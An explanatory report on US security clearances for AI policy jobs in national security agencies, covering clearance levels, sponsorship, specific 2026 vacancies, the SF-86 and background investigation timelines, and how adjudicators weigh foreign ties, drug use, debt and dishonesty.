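# Security clearances in AI policy careers in US national security agencies

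## What a clearance is and which AI policy jobs require one

A security clearance is the US government's decision that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. Information is classified when the government keeps it secret because its release would damage national security. In artificial intelligence (AI) policy, jobs that require a clearance are mainly at the Department of Defense (DoD, also styled the Department of War since September 2025), the intelligence agencies, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Their staff need to read some classified material to track foreign AI programs, plan how the armed forces will use AI, negotiate with other governments about AI and control exports of the chips that run it.

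Security clearances are common. About 4.2 million people held one in October 2019, roughly 1.4 million of them at the Top Secret level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). A DoD official gave the Senate the same total in March 2023.

### Levels, eligibility and access

The government classifies information by how much its unauthorized release would harm national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Most AI policy jobs that need a clearance require Secret or Top Secret, and Top Secret involves a deeper investigation. Each agency sets the level of the information it owns, and the Congressional Research Service notes that agencies may classify similar material differently. Two offices doing similar AI work can therefore require different clearances.

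Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is mostly intelligence material, such as reports that would reveal a source or a method of collection. It is a category of information, not a fourth level. To see it, a person needs a clearance and an additional approval, which has higher standards. In job notices, "TS/SCI" means a Top Secret clearance with that approval.

A person needs more than a clearance to read classified files. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide that researchers at the think tank RAND wrote for the government, separates eligibility from access. Eligibility is the finding, after a background investigation, that a person meets the standards. For access, an agency must also sponsor the person for a position that involves classified material. The person must need the particular information for the work (the "need to know"),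 sign a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, and complete any security briefing. An export-control analyst with a Top Secret clearance, for example, may not read Top Secret war plans unless the work requires it. If the analyst moves to a job without classified work, the clearance may go inactive, but the eligibility stays valid for a set period.

### Suitability, fitness and public trust

All federal employees, contractors and members of the armed forces go through some vetting, even if their work involves no classified information. The hiring agency must judge whether a person's character and conduct suit government work. This judgment is called a suitability determination in the competitive service, which covers most federal jobs and fills them through open, merit-based hiring. It is called a fitness determination for contractors, military personnel and the excepted service, which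 includes intelligence roles. Agencies weigh the same factors in both, including criminal conduct, dishonesty, violence and misconduct in earlier jobs. Each agency can add its own requirements, so two agencies may reach different decisions about people with similar backgrounds.

A public trust position gives no access to classified information, but misconduct or poor judgment in the job could harm the government's work or the public's confidence in it. The agency decides whether someone may hold such a position as part of its suitability or fitness determination. A favorable decision is not a security clearance, though recruiters sometimes call it a "public trust clearance".

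Someone who takes a cleared job needs both a suitability or fitness determination, which covers whether they can be employed, and a clearance, which covers whether they can have access to classified information. A person could in principle pass the first and fail the second.

### Sponsorship and citizenship

Individuals cannot apply for a security clearance on their own. A federal agency must start the process, and it does so because a particular position requires access to classified information. According to the Congressional Research Service, citing the government's personnel office, the government will not request or pay for an investigation until it has offered someone such a position. For a new federal employee, the investigation generally begins after a conditional job offer, which becomes final only if the person passes the vetting.

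Agencies have a financial reason to limit the clearances they require, because the agency that requests a background investigation normally pays for it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the part of DoD that carries out most federal background investigations, charged other agencies $5,410 in 2023 for a standard investigation for a Top Secret clearance and $420 for one for a Secret clearance.

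Employees of private companies seek clearances through their employer. The company tells the agency it works for that an employee needs access, and the agency decides whether to begin the clearance process. Like prospective officials, prospective contractors cannot buy a clearance in advance.

The person must also be a US citizen. A 1995 executive order lets an agency give limited access to a noncitizen with special expertise, but only in "compelling" circumstances and only if investigators can examine the person's previous ten years. A permanent resident planning a career in AI policy should not count on this exception. Dual citizens meet the citizenship requirement, but adjudicators, the officials who decide on eligibility, may look into the second nationality.

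### Four employers and their vacancies

According to the Congressional Research Service, DCSA conducts about 95 percent of background investigations for executive-branch agencies, though at least 21 agencies have authority to run some or all of their own. The sponsoring agency generally makes the final decision, and the official who decides is always a federal employee, not a contractor.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is DoD's central AI office and sits under the department's head of research and engineering. Early in 2026 CDAO advertised for a principal deputy to its chief, a senior executive who would monitor the department's AI strategy, help to establish its practices for responsible AI and sometimes chair its main governing body for data and AI. Applicants had to be US citizens and "able to obtain" a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI. A person with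 no clearance could therefore apply, and DoD would sponsor whomever it chose. In such a case DCSA, which is part of DoD, investigates the person and DoD decides whether to grant the clearance. CDAO was still recruiting under that name in late summer, when it posted the listing *Senior Cloud Engineer* (2026).

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, advertised for a *Technical Director for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from 17 June to 2 July. The director follows the development and adoption of AI by US adversaries, finds gaps in what the agencies collect about it and works on their AI policies. The notice for current federal employees was open only to ODNI's permanent staff and to permanent civilian employees of other agencies who would come on loan. It excluded contractors and the military. Applicants on loan needed "a current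 TS/SCI clearance with polygraph" or the ability to obtain one, and a written endorsement from their own agency. ODNI neither conducts polygraphs nor provides clearances for people on loan, so their home agency must handle both. Most agencies don't use polygraphs in their vetting, as Walsh and colleagues note, so an official from a civilian science agency might struggle to meet the polygraph requirement.

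ODNI also opened the post to outsiders, advertising it with the same duties in a second notice for all US citizens living in the country. Former Peace Corps members could be considered only five full years after leaving. The second notice required applicants to be able to "obtain and maintain" a Top Secret clearance with eligibility for SCI. It didn't list a polygraph among its conditions, but applicants might still face one, since certain intelligence agencies require polygraphs for specific positions. The appointment also depended on a suitability or fitness determination, in addition to the clearance.

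ODNI also posted two notices to recruit a senior adviser on AI and advanced computing, one for current federal employees and another, ODNI's *Senior Advisor Artificial Intelligence & Advanced Compute* (2026), for the public. An outsider who finds an internal ODNI vacancy should check for a public version before giving up. The Central Intelligence Agency investigates ODNI's employees and contractors, but the sponsoring agency generally decides whether to grant the clearance.

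In 2026 the State Department sought an action officer for AI policy in its Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, whose emerging-technology office coordinates foreign policy on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. The officer receives requests, routes classified and unclassified papers to the right people, writes briefings and deals with diplomatic missions and other agencies. Applicants had to be able to "obtain and maintain" a Top Secret clearance, and the department did not mention SCI. The vacancy was open only to the department's own employees, so even an outsider who already held TS/SCI was ineligible. State's Bureau of Diplomatic Security handles the department's investigations and decides who is eligible for a clearance.

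Two Commerce Department offices are relevant here, and their conditions differ sharply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, including those on advanced AI chips. Its *General Engineer* (2026) vacancy, open to the public for a week from 23 February, required TS/SCI. The listing on USAJOBS, the government's jobs site, counted experience with AI, machine learning or semiconductors toward the required engineering background. Later that year, Commerce advertised for an export policy analyst at BIS. The notice does not mention AI, but an analyst who reviews export cases may well encounter it. Commerce required TS/SCI for this job too, and specified that any investigations and clearances "must be completed before the selectee can be placed in the position". An uncleared person could therefore be selected but still have to wait for the vetting to finish before starting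 work and receiving the new salary.

Commerce's other office, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates AI models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In 2026, while it was still called CAISI, the office advertised for a senior cyber offense specialist to test what AI models can do in cyberattacks and brief senior officials on the results. Applicants had to "possess a current TS/SCI clearance" because the job required immediate access to classified intelligence.

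That condition is much harder to meet than being able to obtain a clearance. Since nobody can get a clearance without a sponsor, the vacancy was open in practice only to people the government had already cleared for other work. A security researcher from an AI company who had never worked in government or defense contracting could not have qualified, however skilled or well prepared. For Commerce staff in general, DCSA usually conducts the investigation, and Commerce, as the sponsor, decides whether to grant the clearance.

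### AI policy jobs that usually need no clearance

The same center, CAISI, did not list a clearance, however, among the conditions for a member of technical staff on its Frontier Assessment team. It listed suitability for federal employment, a financial disclosure, drug testing and, for men, registration for the draft. The job still involves national security, since the person evaluates American and foreign AI systems and helps other teams assess risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. An applicant would be wise to ask the hiring office whether a clearance might become necessary later. Such openings are probably few, because the center receives only $10 million a year, according to ABC News.

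Work on dangerous capabilities can produce public results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the center to measure how much AI models help a user with chemistry that could serve good or harmful ends. The government picked chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to begin with. Scale tested about 30 models and published its findings, but withheld the questions so that models could not learn them. People outside government can therefore read and debate the results without a clearance, though it is unclear from the release whether anyone on the project held one.

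Congress has different clearance rules from the executive branch. Members need no clearance, because the Constitution sets the qualifications for their office and Congress cannot add to them by statute. Their staff must hold a clearance and sign a nondisclosure agreement or oath before they can see classified information. An aide who drafts a bill on AI and consumer privacy, or who prepares a hearing from published reports, does not need a clearance, but one who handles military or intelligence programs is much more likely to need one. Requirements can therefore differ between aides with the same job title, depending on their committee and the subjects they cover.

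Most AI policy jobs at think tanks, universities, advocacy groups and AI companies do not require a clearance. A clearance is necessary only where the job requires access to classified information, and an analyst who works from public sources does not need that access and has no agency to act as sponsor. The exceptions are at organizations that do classified work under government contract. The employer must first establish that the particular employee needs access, and the contracting agency then decides whether to start the process. If the classified work takes place on the organization's own premises, those need a government clearance too. Because access depends on the work each employee does, a think tank with a DoD contract may have AI policy staff without clearances, and someone weighing an offer there should ask about the specific project.

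## The SF-86, the background investigation and how long they take

After an agency chooses someone for a cleared job, vetting has six steps: a conditional offer, a questionnaire, early screening, an investigation, adjudication and, for those who pass, continuous vetting. Reaching a decision often takes more than six months. Agencies differ in which checks they add and the order they do them in.

### The conditional offer

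After making the offer, the agency opens the case, requests the level of investigation the job needs and gives the applicant access to the online questionnaire. The applicant also submits fingerprints.

Some early delays are the agency's fault. Investigators send cases back when the package is incomplete, fingerprints are missing or the agency requested the wrong level of investigation, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform. Rejected cases take an average of 12.5 days to resolve, but investigators rejected only 2.9 percent of cases from April to June 2026.

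### The questionnaire

The applicant next completes the SF-86 online. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, estimates in its *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016) that the form takes 150 minutes. But applicants typically take three to ten days to return it, according to agency officials interviewed for *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

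The form covers most of an adult's life, but how far back it goes varies by section. The table draws on the form and on DCSA's *Common SF-86 Errors and Mistakes* (2025), a guide for applicants.

| Subject | How far back | What to list |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 10 years | Every residence of more than 90 days, with no gaps in the history |
| Jobs | 10 years | Every job, including unpaid internships, and every period of unemployment |
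| Schooling | 10 years | Every school attended, plus any earlier degree |
| Foreign contacts | 7 years | Close or continuing contacts, under the test quoted below |
| Foreign travel | 7 years | Every trip except official US government travel, even a day in Canada |
| Conferences and meetings abroad | 7 years | Each event, and any later contact with foreign nationals that came from it |
| Foreign money and property | Ever | Foreign accounts, investments and real estate, including those of a spouse, live-in partner or dependent child |
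| Drug use | 7 years | Illegal use, including marijuana that state law allows; "ever" if the person held a clearance or worked in law enforcement or public safety at the time |
| Finances | 7 years | Delinquent debts, bankruptcies and liens, even if resolved or in dispute |
| Police record | 7 years | Arrests, charges and convictions; "ever" for felony charges, for charges involving firearms, alcohol or drugs, and for domestic violence convictions |

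Applicants must report most police matters even if a court has sealed or expunged the record, with a narrow exception for some expunged federal drug convictions. They don't have to report traffic fines under $300 unless the offense involved alcohol or drugs.

Several less familiar questions matter to people in AI policy. The form asks whether the applicant has, in the past seven years, advised anyone associated with a foreign business or organization, or had contact with a foreign government or its representatives. A researcher who commented on a draft for a British think tank, or briefed an embassy, would probably have to list it. The form also asks about job offers from any foreign national. Read literally, this question covers an offer from a noncitizen manager at an American AI company.

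The SF-86 has a broad test for reportable foreign contacts. Applicants must report "close and/or continuing contact with a foreign national" in the past seven years if they, or their spouse, legal partner or live-in partner, are "bound by affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation" to that person. A foreign national is anyone who is not a citizen or national of the United States, so a green-card holder counts.

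In *'Bound by Affection, Influence, or Obligation'*, an article for a cleared-jobs site, Jones points out that the form doesn't define "close and/or continuing" contact. She reads the phrase to mean that either closeness or continuity is enough, and that common interests alone can be the bond. On that reading, an AI researcher should list a collaborator in Toronto they have swapped drafts with for years, even if the two have never met. DCSA tells applicants to include contacts who have since become US citizens, and to list people even when some details are unknown.

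The guidance conflicts on where to list extended family. DCSA tells applicants to put close extended family abroad in the section on relatives, but that section names only 16 kinds of relative, and Jones notes that grandparents, aunts, uncles and cousins are not among them. She would list a foreign grandmother as a foreign contact. An applicant can ask the agency's security office which section to use, but a relative who meets the test belongs on the form either way.

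Some agencies ask for more than the SF-86. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *e-QIP QC Checklist* requires a separate report from anyone who has had personal contact with non-US people in the past ten years, and another on unofficial foreign travel.

Knowingly concealing a material fact on the SF-86 is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. According to OPM, agencies generally refuse a clearance to people who deliberately falsify the form. The government promises not to use truthful answers about drug use as evidence against the applicant in a later criminal case.

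DCSA returns incomplete or inaccurate forms, so even honest mistakes cause delays. Common errors include giving a post office box as an address, naming a spouse to verify a past job and stretching employment dates to hide a gap. Officials told GAO that corrections typically take two to five days. DCSA officials found errors in 5 percent of applications, while officials at the US Agency for International Development found them in 50 percent.

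A first-time applicant should still expect to fill out the SF-86, although the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire (PVQ) will replace it and two shorter forms. The White House budget office approved the PVQ in November 2023, according to Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86?* (2024). In April 2026, DCSA began using it to collect the updates that clearance holders file every five years, but DCSA had collected only a little over 300 by the end of June. The Performance Accountability Council aims to use the PVQ for all vetting by September 2027.

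### Early screening and interim clearances

The agency's security staff review the form and may ask the applicant for more information. They can then make a preliminary determination, which lets the person start work before the investigation ends. This determination relies on a form that raises no concerns, a fingerprint check and a few of the most useful record searches. From April to June 2026, agencies that reported their times took an average of 24 days to make it for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret, and 11 days for moderate-risk positions, which include Secret.

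Someone who starts work before their investigation is finished still needs an interim clearance to read classified files. The agency may grant one after early checks for problems on the person's SF-86. An applicant with recent drug use or close ties abroad is therefore less likely to get one and may have to wait for the full decision.

About 80 percent of people in vetting can start work before a final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). That figure is of limited use to someone seeking an AI policy job, because only about half of agencies supplied data in the previous quarter and the count includes people in low-risk jobs that need no clearance. Some employers also rule out an early start, as Commerce did for the export policy analyst job at BIS.

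### The investigation and interview

Investigators check the applicant's credit, search federal records and verify past jobs, schools and homes. They interview friends, neighbors, supervisors and coworkers. They may contact a current employer even if the applicant has asked them not to, and may look further back than the form covers to resolve a problem. They can also check federal records on a spouse, live-in partner or immediate family.

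The applicant's main task is the personal interview, where the investigator may ask for an explanation of any answer. DCSA advises bringing paperwork on any debts that went unpaid, including disputed ones. Postponing the interview delays the case. A security freeze on a credit file can prevent investigators from finishing, so OPM tells applicants to have it lifted.

Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph test, and some require a psychological or medical exam. Polygraph examiners may ask about crime, illegal drugs, false statements on security forms, espionage, sabotage, terrorism and the mishandling of classified information, according to the intelligence agencies' joint careers site. *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026), from ClearanceJobs, a jobs site for cleared workers, lists polygraph backlogs among the causes of long waits.

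How long an applicant waits depends partly on DCSA's caseload. Its pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 that spring, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The military and other agencies sent more requests, and DCSA had to follow up on a growing number of alerts about people who were already cleared. DoD had also planned to finish a new computer system for vetting in 2019, but now expects to finish it by the end of September 2027.

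DCSA has started to use AI for some of this work. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official described using it "to make these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human". The headline's "months to hours" probably refers to particular tasks within a case. It can't describe a typical whole case, since DCSA's high-risk investigations averaged 82 days that same spring.

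### Adjudication

An adjudicator weighs the findings against the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), the 2017 directive on eligibility. Most applicants only need to answer any further questions at this stage. Before refusing a clearance, the agency must give the applicant a chance to explain, refute or clarify the information at issue.

For contractors, adjudication is now the longest step. It takes an average of 126 days for a Top Secret clearance, about half the total wait, and 117 days for Secret, according to DCSA figures that ClearanceJobs reported in September 2026. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that eVetting, a service that adjudicates simple cases electronically, gets people to work weeks faster. In 2026, 39 agencies used it, against a target of 68.

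### Continuous vetting

The checks continue after an agency grants a clearance. Continuous vetting runs automated searches of government and public records and alerts security staff when something new appears, such as an arrest. It replaces periodic reinvestigations, which DCSA stopped offering, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. Contractors must still submit an updated PVQ or SF-86 every five years at every clearance level, under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026).

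Alerts can also cause delays. Czyz (2026) reports in *Personnel Vetting*, GAO's testimony to Congress, that they rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors complain that an open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project, and that DCSA gives no reliable timeline for resolving one. Alerts also affect new applicants, because the agency that handles first-time cases also handles the investigations that alerts prompt. Those investigations tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026.

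### Waiting times

The newest figures for how long the whole process takes are the DCSA averages that ClearanceJobs reported in September 2026. They cover only DoD contractor employees, not people an agency hires directly. The Performance Accountability Council's figures cover more of the government, but their high-risk and moderate-risk categories can include some positions without access to classified information.

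| Source and period | Cases covered | Stages measured | Top Secret or high risk | Secret or moderate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearanceJobs, reported September 2026 | DoD contractors, all cases | Initiation to decision | 243 days | 197 days |
| Performance Accountability Council, January–March 2026 | National security positions across the executive branch, fastest 90 percent | Initiation to decision | 148 days | 85 days |
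| Performance Accountability Council, April–June 2026 | DCSA investigations, all cases | Investigation only | 82 days | 57 days |
| Performance Accountability Council, April–June 2026 | DCSA investigations, fastest 90 percent | Investigation only | 67 days | 49 days |
| Intelligence careers site, undated | Applicants to intelligence agencies | Whole process, which may include a polygraph and medical exam | 9–12 months | No separate figure |

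The table's 148-day figure for Top Secret clearances leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, while the 243-day figure for contractors includes them, so the 95-day difference doesn't show how much longer contractors wait than everyone else. If nine applicants wait 100 days each and the tenth applicant waits 500, the average is 100 days for the fastest 90 percent but 140 days for all ten.

High-risk investigations averaged 67 days without the slowest tenth and 82 days with it, which implies that the slowest tenth averaged about 217 days for the investigation alone. An applicant with a complicated history could easily be in that group.

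The figures also cover different groups of applicants. DoD decides on its contractors' clearances, so the 126-day average for adjudicating them is of little use to an applicant to Commerce or State, which decide on their own staff. The intelligence agencies' range is the best guide for someone with an offer from one of those agencies, but it may include time for polygraphs and medical exams that most other applicants never take. For a contractor, the best guide is the 243-day or 197-day average. For direct hires elsewhere, no published average covers all cases from start to finish.

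Changes over time are also easy to misread. In March 2026 ClearanceJobs put most Top Secret investigations for contractors at 120 to 240 days, but that range covered only the fastest 90 percent, so the 243 days reported in September do not show that waits grew. A fairer comparison uses the government-wide figures for the fastest 90 percent, which fell from 206 days in early 2025 to 148 a year later. The earlier figure was 92 days over the goal in force at the time, according to Czyz, and the later one is still almost twice the current target of 75 days.

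### How accurate the figures are

Agencies' timing data have been poor. GAO examined 305 statistics that ODNI used to oversee clearances at seven agencies in the spring of 2024 and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 statistics on timeliness, 36 were inaccurate, 14 of them by 20 percent or more. The seven agencies together report on more than 90 percent of cleared people, though GAO did not choose them to represent all other agencies.

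Most of the timing errors occurred because DCSA removed too many slow cases. It should have removed the tenth that took longest overall and calculated every average from the rest, but it also removed the slowest tenth separately for each stage. This made every stage look faster than it was. The General Services Administration's average time to initiate a case, for example, appeared as 28 days instead of 36, and DoD appeared to meet a goal for contractors that it had missed.

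The error affected 95 percent of the clearances completed across the government, so most of the published figures from 2020 to 2024 are too low. DCSA corrected its method from October 2024, which may explain some of the increase in reported times after that date. ODNI also counted time only from when the applicant submitted the form, which left out up to 15 days spent completing and correcting it. ODNI planned to include that time from fiscal year 2026.

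Counting all cases removes the source of DCSA's error, but the newest figures should still be treated with caution. For the same quarter, and apparently using the same "fastest 90 percent" method, the Performance Accountability Council's main report gives 67 days for a high-risk investigation and its supplement gives 60. Differences of a week or two between published averages shouldn't influence anyone's plans.

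### The effect on hiring

These waits can affect employers such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. In September 2026, about 250 people CISA had screened and hired were still waiting for clearances, its acting director told reporters (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). DiMolfetta (2026) reported the same number in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*.

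CISA had lost about a third of its staff and planned to hire roughly 600 people, so the 250 people in vetting equaled about two-fifths of that target. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the CISA support offices that handle tasks such as clearances were overworked and also needed staff. The 250 people were counted on a single day, and the count doesn't include how long each had waited or how many others had taken different jobs. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting, but it doesn't estimate how many.

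## How foreign ties, drug use and other concerns are judged

Very few facts about a person automatically disqualify them from getting a clearance. Relatives abroad, past drug use and old debts can raise concerns, but an applicant can answer them with evidence. The main exceptions are current illegal drug use, which by law prevents a person from getting a clearance, and lying during the process, which normally leads to refusal.

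### Concerns, mitigating conditions and the whole person

The Director of National Intelligence issued the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (SEAD 4, 2017) as the government's Security Executive Agent, the official who sets clearance policy. The guidelines sort possible concerns under 13 headings: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Under each heading, they list facts that can raise the concern and mitigating conditions that can reduce or remove it.

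If an applicant can't pay their hospital bills, the debt raises a concern under the guideline on finances. Two mitigating conditions may apply if the bills came from an unexpected emergency and the applicant has kept to a repayment plan. Under the whole-person concept, the adjudicator then weighs the debts with all other reliable information about the applicant, good and bad. Relevant factors include how serious, recent and frequent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time and how likely the conduct is to happen again.

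The whole-person concept can also count against an applicant. Several small problems may together suggest poor judgment, even if none would justify a refusal alone, and one serious problem can be enough. Eligibility must be "clearly consistent" with the interests of the United States, and adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favor of national security rather than the applicant.

An agency that has concerns about an applicant can still approve them with a warning, or on conditions such as extra monitoring or regular financial statements. It can also waive a substantial problem if the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the concern.

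### The legal bars

The strictest rule is the Bond Amendment, a 2008 law found in the U.S. Code under *Security clearances; limitations*. It prohibits agencies from granting or renewing a clearance for an addict or an "unlawful user of a controlled substance", and SEAD 4 allows no waiver.

The same law has three more bars, which apply only to SCI, special access programs and Restricted Data (a category of nuclear information). They cover people who served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, people with a dishonorable discharge and people whom a court or agency has declared mentally incompetent. Agencies can waive these bars. Someone who spent two years in prison long ago could therefore get a Secret clearance without a waiver but would need one for TS/SCI.

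Apart from these bars and the citizenship requirement, SEAD 4 leaves the decision to adjudicators' judgment, but employers can set stricter hiring rules. The FBI, for example, automatically excludes anyone with a felony conviction, a default on a federally insured student loan or unfiled tax returns (*Employment Eligibility*, 2023, updated April 2024).

### Foreign ties

SEAD 4 treats foreign influence and foreign preference as separate concerns. Foreign influence is the risk that someone could use an applicant's ties abroad, such as a brother in Moscow, to pressure or persuade them. Foreign preference is the concern that an applicant's actions, such as taking a job with a foreign government, favor another country.

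Contact with a foreign relative, friend or colleague is potentially disqualifying only if it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation, pressure or coercion. Adjudicators consider whether the country is known to target Americans for sensitive information or has links to terrorism. They also consider whether an applicant's wish to help someone abroad could conflict with protecting information or technology. An AI researcher could face such a conflict if a close friend works at a Chinese chip company and would benefit from American technical knowledge.

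Several conditions can mitigate foreign influence:

- The relationship, the country and the other person's job make a conflict of loyalties unlikely.
- The applicant has such deep and longstanding ties to the United States that they would put its interests first.
- The contact is casual and infrequent.
- The contact is on US government business, or the agency has approved it.

Under SEAD 4, ties to a particular country do not automatically disqualify an applicant. In December 2025 a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which hears contractors' clearance cases for DoD, granted eligibility to a man whose wife, according to DoD, was Chinese and worked for the Chinese government. The case also involved drug use. The government appealed, so even a successful applicant may face a challenge.

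Neither holding dual citizenship nor using its rights, such as voting abroad, is disqualifying by itself. Either becomes a problem if it conflicts with US interests or the person tries to conceal it. The 2005 guidelines were stricter about exercising foreign citizenship, and ClearanceJobs (2017) called the revision of this guideline the only major change in SEAD 4. Dual citizens must still disclose a foreign passport when required and use a US passport to enter and leave the United States. Acquiring another citizenship can raise a concern, but the concern is easier to mitigate if the citizenship comes only from birth or parents. If the foreign citizenship conflicts with US security interests, being willing to renounce it can help.

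Foreign financial interests are a concern when they are large enough to expose someone to influence or a conflict of interest. A large stake in a Shenzhen start-up might do that, especially if the applicant's new job involved export controls, but a small bank account left over from a year of study in Berlin is unlikely to.

The guideline on outside activities covers paid or volunteer work with any foreign organization, and with any American organization that analyzes or publishes on defense, foreign affairs or protected technology. Read literally, that includes many AI policy think tanks. But the concern is a conflict with the person's security duties, so a former think tank job should matter much less than an advisory role that someone wants to keep. The concern can be mitigated if a security office finds no conflict, or if the person gives up the role when told of a conflict.

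### Drug use and marijuana

The Bond Amendment applies to current drug users, but SEAD 4 does not define "current" by a number of days. In the Department of Energy's *OHA Case No. PSH-25-0029* (2025), a security office invoked the law against someone who had used cocaine twice between March and May 2024 and admitted it that June. Someone who stops a few weeks before filling out the form may still count as a current user.

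Adjudicators use their judgment about past drug use, considering how recent and frequent it was, the circumstances, and whether the person will abstain. People can help their case by acknowledging the use, avoiding the people and places connected with it, and signing a statement in which they promise to abstain and accept that they could lose their eligibility for any future use. Refusing to commit to stopping is itself a concern.

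State law does not make marijuana use acceptable for a clearance. In a 2026 Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals case, a woman with a state medical card had used it four or five times a week since 2019 for insomnia and anxiety. She admitted that she had learned from her security form in February 2024 that this was illegal under federal law, but she continued until May 2025. Use after such a warning is harder to excuse because it also raises doubts about whether someone will follow rules they disagree with.

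On 23 April 2026, the Justice Department moved two categories of marijuana from Schedule I, the most restrictive class of controlled drugs, to Schedule III: products approved by the Food and Drug Administration, and medical marijuana regulated under a qualifying state license (Justice Department, 2026). By late October, the Drug Enforcement Administration had begun approving more than 900 medical dispensaries, according to Zimmermann (2026).

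Recreational marijuana remained in Schedule I as of early December 2026. The Justice Department had called a hearing on moving the remaining marijuana to Schedule III, and the DEA has posted transcripts for 11 days of it (*Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)*, 2026). The DEA filed its final brief in November (Angell, *DEA files final brief in cannabis rescheduling hearing*, 2026), and opponents had also filed one by 27 November (Angell, *Court blocks DEA medical cannabis restrictions*, 2026).

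Moving marijuana to Schedule III would not by itself solve the problem for applicants who use it, because the Bond Amendment covers unlawful use of drugs in all five schedules. People can lawfully take Schedule III drugs with a valid prescription, but it is unclear whether agencies will treat a state medical card as equivalent. The partial change also left the SF-86's drug questions as they were, according to the trade article *SF-86 Section 23*. A medical marijuana patient should ask the sponsoring agency rather than assume that the new rule protects them.

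ODNI does not appear to have issued new marijuana guidance since the April change. Its earlier guidance, which ClearanceJobs (2024) summarized, was that recreational use remains illegal under federal law but should not be the only factor in a clearance decision. The CURE Act, a bill introduced in September 2026, would stop agencies from denying clearances or federal jobs over past marijuana use (Angell, 2026, *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances*), but it had not become law.

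Some employers publish fixed periods of abstinence as hiring rules, in addition to SEAD 4:

- **CIA:** no marijuana in the 90 days before applying and no other illegal drugs or misuse of prescription medicine in the previous 12 months, according to the CIA's *Ask Molly* (2023). Applicants must also abstain from then on.
- **FBI:** no marijuana in the year before applying and no other illegal drugs in the previous 10 years. The marijuana rule covers use anywhere in the world, including places where it is legal.
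- **National Security Agency (NSA):** the *Prequalification Questions* on the application site linked from NSA vacancies ask about marijuana in the last 90 days. ClearanceJobs had quoted a 12-month limit from NSA forms in 2024, so applicants should check the current notice.

Meeting these limits makes someone eligible to apply but does not guarantee a clearance. The limits also change. For example, the FBI relaxed its approach to past marijuana use several years ago, according to ABC News' *FBI no longer treating an applicant's experience with prostitution as automatic bar* (2026).

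### False and missing answers

Lying about a problem can hurt an applicant more than the problem itself. Past drug use matters less with time, but a lie on a new security form is recent and bears directly on whether the government can trust the person. Under SEAD 4, refusing to give full and truthful answers will "normally result in an unfavorable" decision, but there is no such presumption against past drug use.

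For example, if an applicant used cannabis twice in college and disclosed it three years later, the drug concern would probably be manageable because the three years without cannabis would mitigate it. If the applicant left it out and a former roommate mentioned it to an investigator, the adjudicator would also have to consider deliberate concealment, which the time without cannabis would not mitigate.

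Concealing foreign ties can raise concerns about both honesty and foreign influence. The FBI automatically disqualifies applicants who deliberately misrepresent their drug history, even if the drug use itself would have been acceptable.

An honest mistake is different from a deliberate omission, and an applicant who notices a mistake should correct it promptly. SEAD 4 counts a good-faith correction as mitigating if the person makes it before investigators confront them. Bad advice from a lawyer or security official can also mitigate an omission if the person cooperates fully once they learn what the rules require.

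On the SF-86, the government promises not to use truthful answers about drug use against the applicant in a criminal case. The promise does not cover false answers or the separate questions about police records, and adjudicators can still consider the drug use when they decide on the clearance.

### Debt, criminal records and mental health care

Debt can suggest poor judgment or make someone vulnerable to bribery. Debt is less serious if it arose from events beyond the person's control, such as job loss or divorce, and they acted responsibly. A repayment plan can help, as can documents that support disputing the debt. Failing to file tax returns is a separate concern, even for someone with no debts.

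Criminal conduct can count against an applicant even without a charge or conviction. Being on parole or probation also raises a concern. Restitution, a good work record and time without further offenses can mitigate these concerns.

Mental health counseling alone cannot count against an applicant. Concerns can arise from an inpatient stay, failure to follow prescribed treatment or a professional's opinion that a condition may impair judgment. Following treatment that controls the condition mitigates these concerns, so avoiding care for fear of losing a clearance could hurt the applicant's case.

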